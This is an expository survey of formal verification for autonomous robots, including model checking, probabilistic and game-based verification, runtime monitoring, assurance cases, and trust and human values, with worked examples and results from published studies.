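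In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) rewrote the robot's rules in Brahms, a language for modelling people and machines that work together. Its basic construct, "when this holds, do that", closely matches those rules. A translator then turned the Brahms model into Promela. The model also contains the house, a clock and a person, who can watch television, go to the living room or the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing.

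They checked four properties:

- If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the person sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If somebody is on the sofa with the television on, the robot eventually comes over and asks about watching together.
- At 5 p.m., the robot comes to believe that the person's medicine is due.

All four properties held. SPIN explored 652,573 states for three of them and 746,497 for the one about television, taking 20 to 31 seconds and at least 10 GB of memory. The medicine property is weaker than the requirement behind it, that the robot remind the person, because a robot that believed the medicine was due but said nothing would still satisfy the property.

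The modelled person had a very limited life, so Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, tried more realistic ones. Somebody lived in the Robot House for about four and a half days while the sensors produced a log of 569 entries, each marking the start or end of an activity. The team checked slightly revised versions of the properties against four models of the person:

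| Model of the person | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| six options each hour, noon to 9 p.m. | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 s |
| replay of the log's first 21 hours | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 s |
| free choice among 26 activities | 1,122,836 to 1,300,161 | 104 to 111 s |
| free choice among 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4,248,201 to 4,587,998 | 848 to 872 s |

SPIN found no errors with any of them. The replay stops at 21 hours because the full log needed more symbolic names than SPIN allows. It covers only a single run, so it loses the main advantage of model checking, but engineers can compare it with what the real robot did in those hours. All these checks assume perfectly accurate sensors.

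Dixon and colleagues reached quite different verdicts with a smaller model. They translated the rules by hand for NuSMV and added two features missing from the 2014 model. First, each behaviour has a priority, and a higher-priority behaviour can interrupt some of the others. Answering the door has priority 70, warning about the fridge 60 and going to the kitchen 40. Of these three, only the kitchen trip can be interrupted. Second, the sensors can change freely, whereas in the 2014 model the doorbell never rang. The model has 130,593 reachable states, and each check took between 6 and 13 seconds.

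| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the person doesn't know, the robot eventually goes to the living room and says so. | false |
| The same, once the robot has scheduled the warning. | true |
| If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there. | false |
| The same, if the robot also schedules the trip at some point. | false |
| If somebody has been watching television and the robot hasn't joined in for an hour, it eventually comes to the sofa and suggests it. | false |
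| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray goes up and the robot then records this. | true |
| An open fridge interrupts a trip to the kitchen at the next step, unless the tray is moving. | true |

The researchers had predicted all seven verdicts. They could no longer prove any of the properties that held in 2014, because something more urgent might always come first. Going from 6 activities to 133 combinations had made the other model about 14 times larger without changing any verdicts. Adding detail to a model helps only if the property being checked depends on that detail, and here the competition between behaviours mattered far more than the variety of a person's activities.

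The four failures are not necessarily faults in the robot. The first may only mean that somebody closed the fridge while the robot was answering the door. Interruptions that keep the robot from ever reaching the kitchen would be a more serious problem for the person. Dixon and colleagues ran NuSMV with counterexamples switched off, so the published results do not distinguish these cases. An engineer would have to examine the counterexample traces before choosing a repair.

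### When the model and the robot disagree

The main weakness of model checking is that a model checker cannot compare its model with the robot. In *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) measured how much the two can differ when the robot BERT 2 hands over a table leg, a task that depends on sensors for gaze, hand position and hand pressure. They estimated how often the handover succeeds using a probabilistic PRISM model, a physics simulation that ran the robot's real control code, and trials with people. They set success thresholds of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

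| Estimate, in order | Handovers that succeed |
|---|---|
| model, guessing that each sensor is right 95% of the time | almost 100% |
| simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| trials, ten people with ten attempts each | 88% |
| simulation after adjustment, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| model with sensor error rates from the trials | almost 100% |
| model in which each sensor gives one reading per handover | 90.0% |
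| the same, with a 2% chance that the grip fails | 88.2% |
| the same, with a 0.2% chance that motion planning fails | 88.0% |

The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, a failure the modellers had not thought of. But it did so in 20% of runs, compared with only 3 of 100 separate tests of the real robot. In the trials with people, the grip failed twice, the pressure sensor missed a real pull seven times, and the location sensor failed three times. One simulated run ended in a software crash, which never happened in the trials.

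Better sensor figures did not improve the PRISM model at first, because it let the robot reread its sensors until they all agreed or 100 seconds had passed, so a false reading hardly mattered. This was a mistake, since the error rates from the trials applied to whole handovers rather than single readings. Once the team limited each sensor to one reading, the estimate dropped to 90%.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's last figure is (1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880, and the first three factors come from the same trials that gave 88%. The simulation isn't independent evidence either, because the team had adjusted it to match those trials. The earlier disagreement was more useful because it exposed the dropped legs and the misunderstanding about sensor readings. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to 93%, so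 the robot meets the threshold for the laboratory but not for the factory.

The team also checked other requirements, without trying to make the results agree:

| Requirement | Probability in the model | Simulations passed | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is ready, the robot hands over the leg. | 0.880 | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| The robot times out, or decides whether to release. | 0.998 | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
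| The hand does not close when the person is too close. | 0.925 | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| The robot starts at restricted speed. | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Within 10 cm of a person, the hand moves slower than 250 mm/s. | not modelled | situation never arose | 90 of 90 |

No method would have been enough alone. BERT 2 has no proximity sensor, so nothing prevents its hand from closing when somebody is too near. The model exposed this problem, although all the simulations and trials had passed. The model did not include speeds, so only the physical and simulated robots could reveal that BERT 2 sometimes starts too fast.

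### Mistakes in the formulas, and drafts by language models

The perfect score for handing over the leg in simulation came from a mistake in the specification. The program that judged the runs treated the person as ready only when the sensors reported it, so a run did not count if a sensor failed to detect that the person was ready. In the trials, observers judged readiness by watching the person, and ten handovers failed.

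People now also use language models to draft formulas and system models from English descriptions or from code. This could save much of the labour of modelling, which took 12 person-weeks for the Remote Agent. A model checker rejects a draft with a syntax error, but it accepts a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. For example, one of BERT 2's requirements was that the robot always reaches a decision within a threshold of time. Webster and colleagues interpreted "decision" as a decision to release the leg, started the clock when the sensors approved, and set the limit at 2 seconds after consulting the robot's users. The English sentence contains none of these details, so a language model given only that sentence would have to fill them in, and a wrong formula would look as precise as a correct one.

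A formula can also pass because the situation it describes hardly comes up. The requirement that BERT 2 never hand over the leg to somebody who isn't ready held with probability 1. But the person in the model was cooperative, and their gaze, hand position and pressure were always right, so the check barely tested the requirement, and the situation never came up in the trials.

Engineers can catch many such errors by trying the formula on a few short traces whose verdicts they already know, or by planting a fault in the model to see whether the check fails. They should be more careful if one language model drafts both the system model and the specification, because the same misunderstanding can appear in both and make the check pass. Webster and colleagues raise a similar objection to using a single formal model for both testing and model checking, since both inherit its mistakes.

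### Requirements that meet the hardware

Restricted English is another way to reduce ambiguity. In FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, engineers write sentences in a fixed pattern, and the tool translates them into temporal logic. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, used it for a robotic arm meant to find a good place to grasp a spent rocket stage, grip it and pull it closer without a collision. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the team formalised 20 requirements. They had first modelled the system's architecture, which led them to reorganise parts of it.

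The team then verified the grasping algorithm against the requirements in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that programs meet their specifications, so this part was theorem proving rather than model checking. They also used the requirements to generate runtime monitors, which watch the running system and report when it violates a property. They ran the monitors in simulation and on a testbed with a real arm, where the monitors detected faults that the team had deliberately introduced.

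Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation also turned out not to fit the limitations of the physical equipment, as Farrell and colleagues recount in their 2026 report on reliable autonomous systems. A proof cannot reveal this mismatch because it takes the requirements as given. Running the same monitors in simulation and on the hardware makes the mismatch easier to find, since a difference in the verdicts cannot come from two people reading a requirement differently.

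### Monitoring a model's assumptions

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold while the robot works. The fridge model, for example, assumed that people close the door only after a warning. This can be written as G((open ∧ ¬warn) → X open), meaning that whenever the door is open and the robot isn't warning anybody, the door is still open in the next state. A monitor for this formula only needs to store the previous state. If somebody closes the door without a warning, the monitor reports it, and the engineer knows that the proof does not cover what happens next.

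Unlike a model checker, a monitor checks only one trace, and only the part that has already happened, so it can catch violations of safety properties but usually not of liveness properties. It also relies on sensors. If it reads the same faulty door sensor as the robot, it will make the same error, so Webster and colleagues recommend independent sensors for real-world checks.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies this approach to Autoware, an open-source system for driverless vehicles. The controller node receives a planned path as a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed, and computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the model has infinitely many states, and Ishii uses a theorem prover instead of a model checker. The prover, KeYmaera X,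 is for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

The model describes the waypoint from the vehicle's point of view, as x metres ahead and y metres to the left. If the vehicle has speed v and acceleration a and drives along an arc of curvature k, then

x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a,

where the prime means rate of change. When the vehicle drives straight ahead, k is 0 and x shrinks at exactly the vehicle's speed. The model does not copy Autoware's steering formula. It allows any curvature and acceleration that meet certain conditions, chiefly that the arc passes within a distance ε of the waypoint, that the acceleration stays within limits, and that enough distance remains to reach the right speed. As long as Autoware's commands meet these conditions, the model covers its behaviour, provided that the vehicle moves as the equations describe.

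Ishii proved two properties of this model. The safety property is that the vehicle always stays within the permitted band around the arc, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness property is that if the vehicle is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings it there at the right speed.

The next question was whether Autoware really keeps to the conditions. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, once in a simple simulator and once in AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine. A script then split the recordings into stretches, each leading up to one waypoint, and checked the conditions at every step. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

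| Stretch of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| conditions met throughout, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| conditions met throughout, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| conditions broken later, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| conditions broken later, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Most importantly, the vehicle reached the waypoint whenever the monitor found no violation, at every tolerance that Ishii tried. The evidence for this is experimental, because the proven liveness property only establishes that suitable accelerations exist, not that Autoware chooses them. The evidence excludes 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM, where planning or control failures left no logs to analyse.

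Stricter tolerances reduced the share of stretches that passed. With a tolerance of 0.05 m, 63.9% of stretches in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM met all the conditions and reached the waypoint. Ishii concludes that the controller is accurate to about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The tests used no real vehicle, and the properties cover following a path, not avoiding other road users.

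The monitor worked on recordings, although Ishii considers it light enough to run during a drive. Designers would then have to choose what the vehicle does when a condition fails. The vehicle sometimes reached the waypoint even after a condition failed, so an emergency stop every time would be excessive. Slowing down or switching to a simpler controller may be enough, but someone has to verify that response too.

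### From a verdict to an assurance case

Regulators and customers want to know whether the robot is safe enough to use, which a result about a model doesn't settle. An assurance case connects that result to the safety of the robot itself. It starts from a main claim, such as "this robot can safely hand parts to workers", and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them.

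A passed check can serve as evidence for one of the smaller claims, but the case should also argue that the formula expresses the requirement, that the model includes every behaviour that matters, that its assumptions hold where the robot will work, and that the tool is reliable. Reviews and sample traces can support the first of these arguments, comparison with trials can support the second, and monitoring can support the third. Webster and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends keeping these reasons for confidence separate from the safety argument itself, so that readers can distinguish doubts about the robot from doubts about the evidence.

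When the methods give different estimates of a system's reliability, the claim can be based on the lowest. Webster and colleagues give the example of three methods that put reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, all of which support the claim that it is at least 92%. This is sensible if the methods could have gone wrong in different ways, but if they all depend on the same measurements, as BERT 2's final estimates largely did, their agreement adds little to the evidence from any one of them.

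The claim must also state the conditions behind the evidence. BERT 2's 88% applies to people who know the robot and want the handover to work. Eight of the ten participants had experience in robotics, and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. An assurance case for a factory with untrained workers would need new trials.

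## Checking properties that hold only with some probability

BERT 2 handed over the table leg in 88 of 100 trials, so the yes-or-no property "if the person is ready, the robot hands over the leg" is false of it. The same property would be false of a robot that failed once in a million attempts. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) consider probabilities essential for modelling robots, because robots work around people and unexpected obstacles and have imperfect sensors and motors. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), FDR checks the logic and timing of an inspection robot, and a separate PRISM model covers random collisions, radiation spikes and battery depletion.

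A probabilistic specification limits how often something may go wrong. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models*, one requirement for a mail-delivery robot is that its probability of running out of power away from a charger stays below 0.5, given a starting battery capacity of 20 and a charge step of 4. This limit is lenient, but writing it down lets people argue for a stricter one.

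### Chance and choice

A robot's next state depends partly on chance, such as whether a wheel slips, and partly on decisions, such as which corridor to take. A Markov decision process models the two separately. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines it as a tuple (S, s̄, A, δ, AP, L). S, A, AP and L are the states, actions, atomic propositions and labels of an ordinary model, and s̄ is the starting state. The new element is δ, which gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters, such as the battery level.

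Suppose the hospital cart can take either of two corridors, with these invented probabilities:

| Action at the start | Delivered | Back at the start | Stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| short corridor | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| long corridor | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |

A strategy is a rule for choosing an action based on the history so far, possibly at random. It is memoryless if it uses only the current state. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance remains, so the model becomes a Markov chain in which delivery has a definite probability.

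### Bounds that hold for every strategy

The logic PCTL replaces the A and E of CTL with an operator that bounds a probability. P≥0.95[F delivered] means the cart eventually delivers with probability at least 0.95. In a Markov decision process, the formula is true only if the bound holds under every strategy.

Let p be the probability of delivery if the cart always takes the short corridor. The cart delivers at once with probability 0.80 and returns to its starting point with probability 0.15, where its chance of delivery is again p. So p = 0.80 + 0.15p, which gives p = 0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.941. The formula is therefore false, although always taking the long corridor achieves 0.97. Taking the short corridor once and the long one after a return gives 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.97 = 0.9455. No strategy does worse than 0.941, because some memoryless strategy without random choices always attains the lowest probability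 of reaching a state, and the cart has only two such strategies.

For an "at least" bound, the model checker thus needs the minimum probability over all strategies, because if the minimum meets the bound, every strategy does. For an "at most" bound, it needs the maximum. P≤0.05[F stranded] is false because the cart gets stranded with probability 0.05/0.85 ≈ 0.059 if it always takes the short corridor, even though the long one keeps the risk at 0.03. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) applies this rule to plans that allow an agent several actions. If even the worst choices among the allowed actions meet the threshold, the agent can choose freely among them.

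Whether the failed check matters depends on who picks the corridor. If porters send the cart wherever they like, 0.941 is the relevant figure. If the cart's software picks, the engineer can look for a strategy that meets the bound, and the tool returns "take the long corridor". This is strategy synthesis, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift towards it in robotics. They cite a project with mobile robots in offices and care homes, whose control software repeatedly solved Markov decision processes as the map of the building changed. In a real-world trial with underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, synthesised strategies outperformed hand-designed ones.

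### Computing the worst case

For large models, tools mostly use value iteration, which improves an estimate for every state in rounds. For a lower bound, the delivered state starts with the value 1 and all others with 0. In each round, the tool averages the values of the possible next states for each action, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the smallest average. The cart's new value is therefore the smaller of 0.80 + 0.15 × (old value) and 0.97. Starting from 1 instead of 0 gives an upper bound, with the stranded state fixed at 0:

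| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8000 | 0.9500 |
| 2 | 0.9200 | 0.9425 |
| 3 | 0.9380 | 0.9414 |
| 4 | 0.9407 | 0.9412 |

The lower bound after n rounds is the worst-case probability of delivery within n attempts. After two rounds, the upper bound is below 0.95, which is enough to refute the formula.

Many tools used to compute only the lower bounds and stop when these barely changed. This can give arbitrarily wrong results, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recall in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. For example, on each trip down a corridor, the cart might make its delivery with probability 0.0005, get stranded with probability 0.0005, and otherwise return to the start. The true probability of delivery is 0.5, but the first round of computation changes the lower bound by only 0.0005, so a tool that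 stops at changes below 0.001 would report 0.0005. A tool that computes both bounds can stop when the gap between them is small enough. But upper bounds need extra care, because a loop in which the robot can stay forever may keep them at 1.

For a single operator such as F or U applied to plain facts, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model. Full LTL takes longer. The automaton for the fridge rule relied on a guess that the robot would never warn again, but here, whether such a guess is right can depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. The tool therefore needs an automaton that works without guesses, and the checking time becomes doubly exponential in the length of the formula. State explosion is also still a problem, although symbolic methods help when the model has a regular structure. A study of the Bluetooth protocol, for instance, analysed Markov chains with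 more than 10¹⁰ states.

PRISM is probably the most widely used tool for such models. It has its own simple language for describing states and transitions, which the newer tool Storm also accepts. Both can return the minimum or maximum probability, written P<sub>min=?</sub> or P<sub>max=?</sub>, instead of a yes or no. The probability is usually more informative, since 0.941 and 0.2 both fail a required minimum of 0.95.

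### Reliability against time

The long corridor is more reliable but slower. PRISM can account for time using rewards, which are numbers attached to states or actions, such as minutes or units of energy. Suppose each attempt at the short corridor takes 2 minutes, whether or not it succeeds, and the long one takes 6. The expected time until delivery is infinite under every strategy, because the cart may get stranded and never deliver. The sensible measure is therefore the expected time until the cart either delivers or gets stranded.

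| Strategy | Probability of delivery | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| always short | 0.941 | 2.35 |
| short once, then long | 0.9455 | 2.90 |
| always long | 0.970 | 6.00 |

If the hospital requires 0.95, the fastest solution is for the cart to commit to a corridor at random before each delivery, choosing the long one with probability 0.306 and the short one otherwise. This gives exactly 0.95 and takes 3.47 minutes on average. But it meets the bound only on average over many deliveries, since about seven patients in ten are served by the short corridor, at 0.941. A hospital that wants 0.95 for each patient has to use the long corridor every time.

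The best compromises form a Pareto curve, on which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show one for a mobile robot that must balance avoiding collisions, reaching its target and saving energy. The tool can compute such a curve, but people still have to choose a point on it.

### People who make their own choices

A Markov decision process treats all open choices alike. Verification assumes the worst about all of them, and synthesis assumes that the designer controls them all, so neither fits a corridor that the cart shares with people. Suppose a visitor is standing in the short corridor. If the visitor steps aside, the cart delivers with probability 0.99 and gets stranded with probability 0.01. Otherwise, the cart returns to the start. Verification gives a delivery probability of 0, because the cart might try the short corridor forever while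 the visitor never moves. Synthesis gives 0.99, but only by assuming that the designer can make the visitor step aside.

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. The formula ⟨⟨cart⟩⟩P≥0.95[F delivered] is true if the cart has a strategy that delivers with probability at least 0.95 whatever strategies the other players use. It is true here because taking the long corridor gives a delivery probability of 0.97 whatever the visitor does. This figure is cautious because it assumes nothing about the visitor's behaviour. If the visitor steps aside with any fixed probability above zero, a cart that keeps trying the short corridor achieves 0.99. The engineer has to decide whether to make that assumption.

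When players move at the same time, such as two robots approaching the same spot, the model is a concurrent stochastic game. The best strategies may then include random choices, since an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Players often have different aims that do not directly conflict, and in these cases the tool PRISM-games can look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and pick one with the highest total benefit. Researchers have also used stochastic games as the basis for a logic of trust between people and robots.

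Games are harder to solve than Markov decision processes. Deciding whether a player in a turn-based game can reach a goal with a given probability is in both NP and coNP, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, say the same of closely related games in which later rewards count for less. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, report that OpenAI found a faster algorithm in October 2026 for a class that includes these reachability games. It takes 2^O((log L)²) steps for an input of length L, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Their own algorithm takes N^O(2ᵏ) operations for a game of size N with k random states, which is polynomial if k is fixed. But 2ᵏ is already 1,024 with ten random states, so the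 algorithm has little practical use for robot models, which typically have many random states. In practice, tools for games also rely on value iteration.

### When the robot cannot tell where it is

All these strategies require the robot to know the current state. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, it receives only an observation, which several states may share, and its strategy can use only past observations and actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a small grid that must reach a goal without entering a hazard but cannot distinguish two of the squares. If it always makes the same move for the observation those squares share, its chance of success is zero. It can succeed by moving east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the right square, and then moving south.

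The robot in effect keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Beliefs vary continuously, so a model with six states can have infinitely many of them. This makes the basic check undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such model, whether some strategy eventually reaches the goal with at least a given probability. Tools instead compute lower and upper bounds from a finite selection of beliefs, or consider only strategies with limited memory. The problem becomes decidable when the number of steps is limited, so replacing "eventually" with a deadline is even more useful here than in ordinary model checking.

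### Sampling runs instead of searching

If a model is too large to search, a tool can simulate many random runs and count the successes. This is statistical model checking. It needs very little memory, because it never stores the whole set of states, but its answer comes with an error margin ε and a probability δ of being wrong by more than that. According to a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, it is enough to sample

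k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, however large the model is. An estimate within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. To be sure of separating the cart's 0.941 from the required 0.95, ε must be about 0.004, which takes roughly 115,000. BERT 2's 500 simulated handovers give a margin of about 6 percentage points by the same formula. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which is also reliable and needs fewer runs, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1. They found that many existing tools use textbook approximations that are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows.

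Sampling works best for Markov chains and properties with a time limit. Open choices are a more serious obstacle, because a simulator has to resolve them somehow. If it picks the cart's corridor by a fair coin toss at the start of each attempt, the estimate converges to 0.885/0.925 ≈ 0.957. The cart then appears to satisfy "at least 0.95", and more runs would not reveal the strategy that achieves only 0.941.

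### When the probabilities are estimates

The cart's probabilities would have to come from sources such as trials, expert opinion or, for perception, measured error rates. If the long corridor's 0.97 came from 97 successes in 100 trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.915 to 0.994, so the trials do not establish that it meets the bound of 0.95. The same success rate over 500 trials (485 successes) would be just enough. Repeated attempts can also amplify errors in the estimates. If the short corridor's true probabilities are 0.78 for delivery and 0.07 for stranding the cart, the overall probability of delivery falls from 0.941 to 0.918, a drop slightly larger than the original error of 0.02.

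An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a range. The model checker looks for the worst case over all strategies and all probabilities within the ranges, so a property that passes holds for every combination. If the ranges are wide, the result may be inconclusive because the engineer knows too little about the probabilities.

One remedy is to keep collecting data and recomputing the ranges until the result is precise enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that most earlier versions of this procedure had flawed correctness proofs. Those versions applied the full confidence level to each round separately, even though the chance of an error grows as rounds are repeated. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, whose guarantee covers all rounds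 together, and their tool needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

A robot can also update the ranges while it works. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects the mooring chains of floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet if necessary. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail or, very rarely, cause catastrophic damage. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which assigns transitions rates instead of probabilities. An event with rate λ happens within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The vehicle should clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of damage at or below 5% and its expected energy use within the remaining battery charge.

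The vehicle estimates the rate of failed attempts, which are common, by combining a prior estimate λ₀ with its observations. After n failures in time t, the new estimate is (t₀λ₀ + n)/(t₀ + t), where t₀ is the amount of observation time the prior counts as. With λ₀ = 0.0163 and t₀ = 10, one failure in the next 10 time units raises the estimate to about 0.058. Experts may disagree about λ₀ and t₀, so the method accepts ranges for both and returns a range for the rate.

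Damage is so rare that the vehicle will probably never observe it. For such events, the method needs only a few statements of confidence, such as 88% that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ and another 10% that it is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. It then computes the lowest and highest estimates that any prior consistent with these statements would give. After t time units without damage, the remaining 2% of doubt alone puts the upper estimate at about 0.0075/t, which is far above 10⁻⁷ for any realistic mission.

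In the demonstration, the vehicle had six chains to inspect. Before each cleaning attempt, it used PRISM-PSY, an extension of PRISM that accepts ranges of rates, to check the possible plans for the remaining chains. It had 64 plans to check at the first chain and 32 at the second. At the third chain, all eight plans met the requirements, so the vehicle chose the one that cleaned the most chains, but the attempt failed. The updated ranges ruled out one plan, and the second attempt failed too. After that failure, five plans remained, and the third attempt succeeded. By the time the vehicle reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one already clean.

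Model checking took nearly all the computing time, which grew exponentially with the number of chains left. A wind farm with dozens of chains would therefore need a different way of searching the plans. The 5% limit on damage also depends heavily on the experts' initial confidence, which a few missions without damage can hardly test.

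## Why verification is being extended to human values

The requirements for the underwater vehicle all concerned how well it did its job. A robot that works among people can meet every such requirement and still treat those people badly. They may rely on it too much, it may act against their wishes, or they may be unable to find out why it did something.

In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) consider "no collisions" an insufficient specification for a driverless car. A car following only that rule could wait all day to join a busy motorway, because the safest time to join is when no other vehicle is near. A liveness property, such as "the car eventually joins", requires it to move but doesn't cover how it treats the drivers it pulls in front of. Similarly, a rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright, but if it does too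 much of the work, the patient loses the benefit of the exercise.

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) attributes a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot to the driver trusting the system too much. If the specification of a driver-assistance system assumes an attentive driver, an inattentive driver can die even when the system meets it. After an accident, people also need to find out why the machine acted as it did. Farrell and colleagues list regulators, investigators and lawyers among those who need explanations, for example to settle a compensation claim.

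### Whether the robot is trying to help

Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, divides trustworthiness into at least two parts: reliability, which is whether the robot works dependably and predictably, and beneficiality, which is whether it is trying to help people rather than harm them. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, illustrate the difference with the film *The Terminator*, where people would rather the robot were unreliable because of what it intends to do. They also mention real systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows. Such a system may serve its owner well, so assessing beneficiality requires first deciding whose benefit counts.

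Intentions matter even when two robots behave identically. Suppose two care robots each bring a resident a glass of water every afternoon. One robot's goal is to keep the resident healthy, and the other's is to use up the bottled water its maker sells. They behave the same way until a doctor restricts the resident's fluids, and then only the first robot stops. A model that included the doctor's order would reveal this difference without mentioning goals. But no model includes everything, and a robot's goals help predict what it will do in situations the modellers left out.

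Fisher argues that engineers can discover a robot's goals by reading its program, which is impossible with a person. This requires the program to store its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent does. "The robot intends to fetch water" then becomes an atomic proposition, and a model checker can determine when it is true. Fisher therefore expects verification to raise confidence in beneficiality even more than in reliability. A neural network has no such list of goals, so the argument covers only robots whose decisions come from readable rules.

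Fisher, List and colleagues report in *Ethics and Trust* (2019) that Andreas Matthias was less hopeful at a seminar in April 2019. He said that certifying a robot can justify trust in a process but not in the robot's values, which would have to match those of the individual user. The two positions are partly compatible, because verification can show that a robot pursues the goals its designers wrote down, but not that a particular resident shares them.

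### Trust and trustworthiness

Mousavi and colleagues define trust as the belief or attitude that a system helps its users achieve their goals, particularly in uncertain and risky situations. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. The Tesla driver trusted too much. Salehi Fathabadi's *The Trust-Safety Divide* describes train operators who trust too little. They don't understand the decisions of a control system that engineers have proved safe, so they override it, which makes the railway less safe and less efficient.

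Kerstin Eder told the 2019 seminar that people can gain and lose trust repeatedly, while a system's trustworthiness should be demonstrable. A passed check is therefore evidence of trustworthiness, but it may not change anyone's trust. Kai Spiekermann distinguished two kinds of trust by how people react when it fails. People feel disappointed when a car they merely relied on breaks down, but betrayed when a friend doesn't show the commitment they expected. These two kinds of trust correspond closely to reliability and beneficiality.

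Even engineers who only want to build a trustworthy robot need to consider trust, because it changes how people behave. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people become less cautious around machines as they get used to them. A proof that assumes people keep their distance may therefore stop applying after a few months. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also argue that people have to perceive a robot as safe, which may require a much larger safety margin than avoiding collisions does. Experiments with people are needed to establish how large this margin should be, and a model checker can then check that the robot keeps to it.

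### Which qualities count

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023 gives nine characteristics of software quality: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. In their June 2026 report on reliable autonomous systems, which grew out of a workshop with 30 participants, Farrell and colleagues add seven more:

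| Added quality | What it requires |
|---|---|
| privacy | Nobody gets inappropriate access to data, especially personal data, including data used for training. |
| robustness | The system keeps working, perhaps less well, despite faults or incorrect input. |
| trustworthiness | The system respects human autonomy, prevents harm, and is fair and explicable. |
| sustainability | The system doesn't overburden the environment, and it benefits all human beings. |
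| ethics, responsibility and accountability | The system adheres to ethical norms, constraints and regulations. |
| social and cultural norms | The system follows many of the norms that people follow, especially when it works closely with them. |
| transparency | People can trace and explain what the system does, know that they are dealing with an AI system, and get a true picture of its abilities. |

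One of these qualities, robustness, belongs with dependability rather than with human values in the sense used here. The qualities also overlap, since explicability is hard to separate from transparency. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability have no universally accepted definitions, and they hope to see standardised terminology within ten years.

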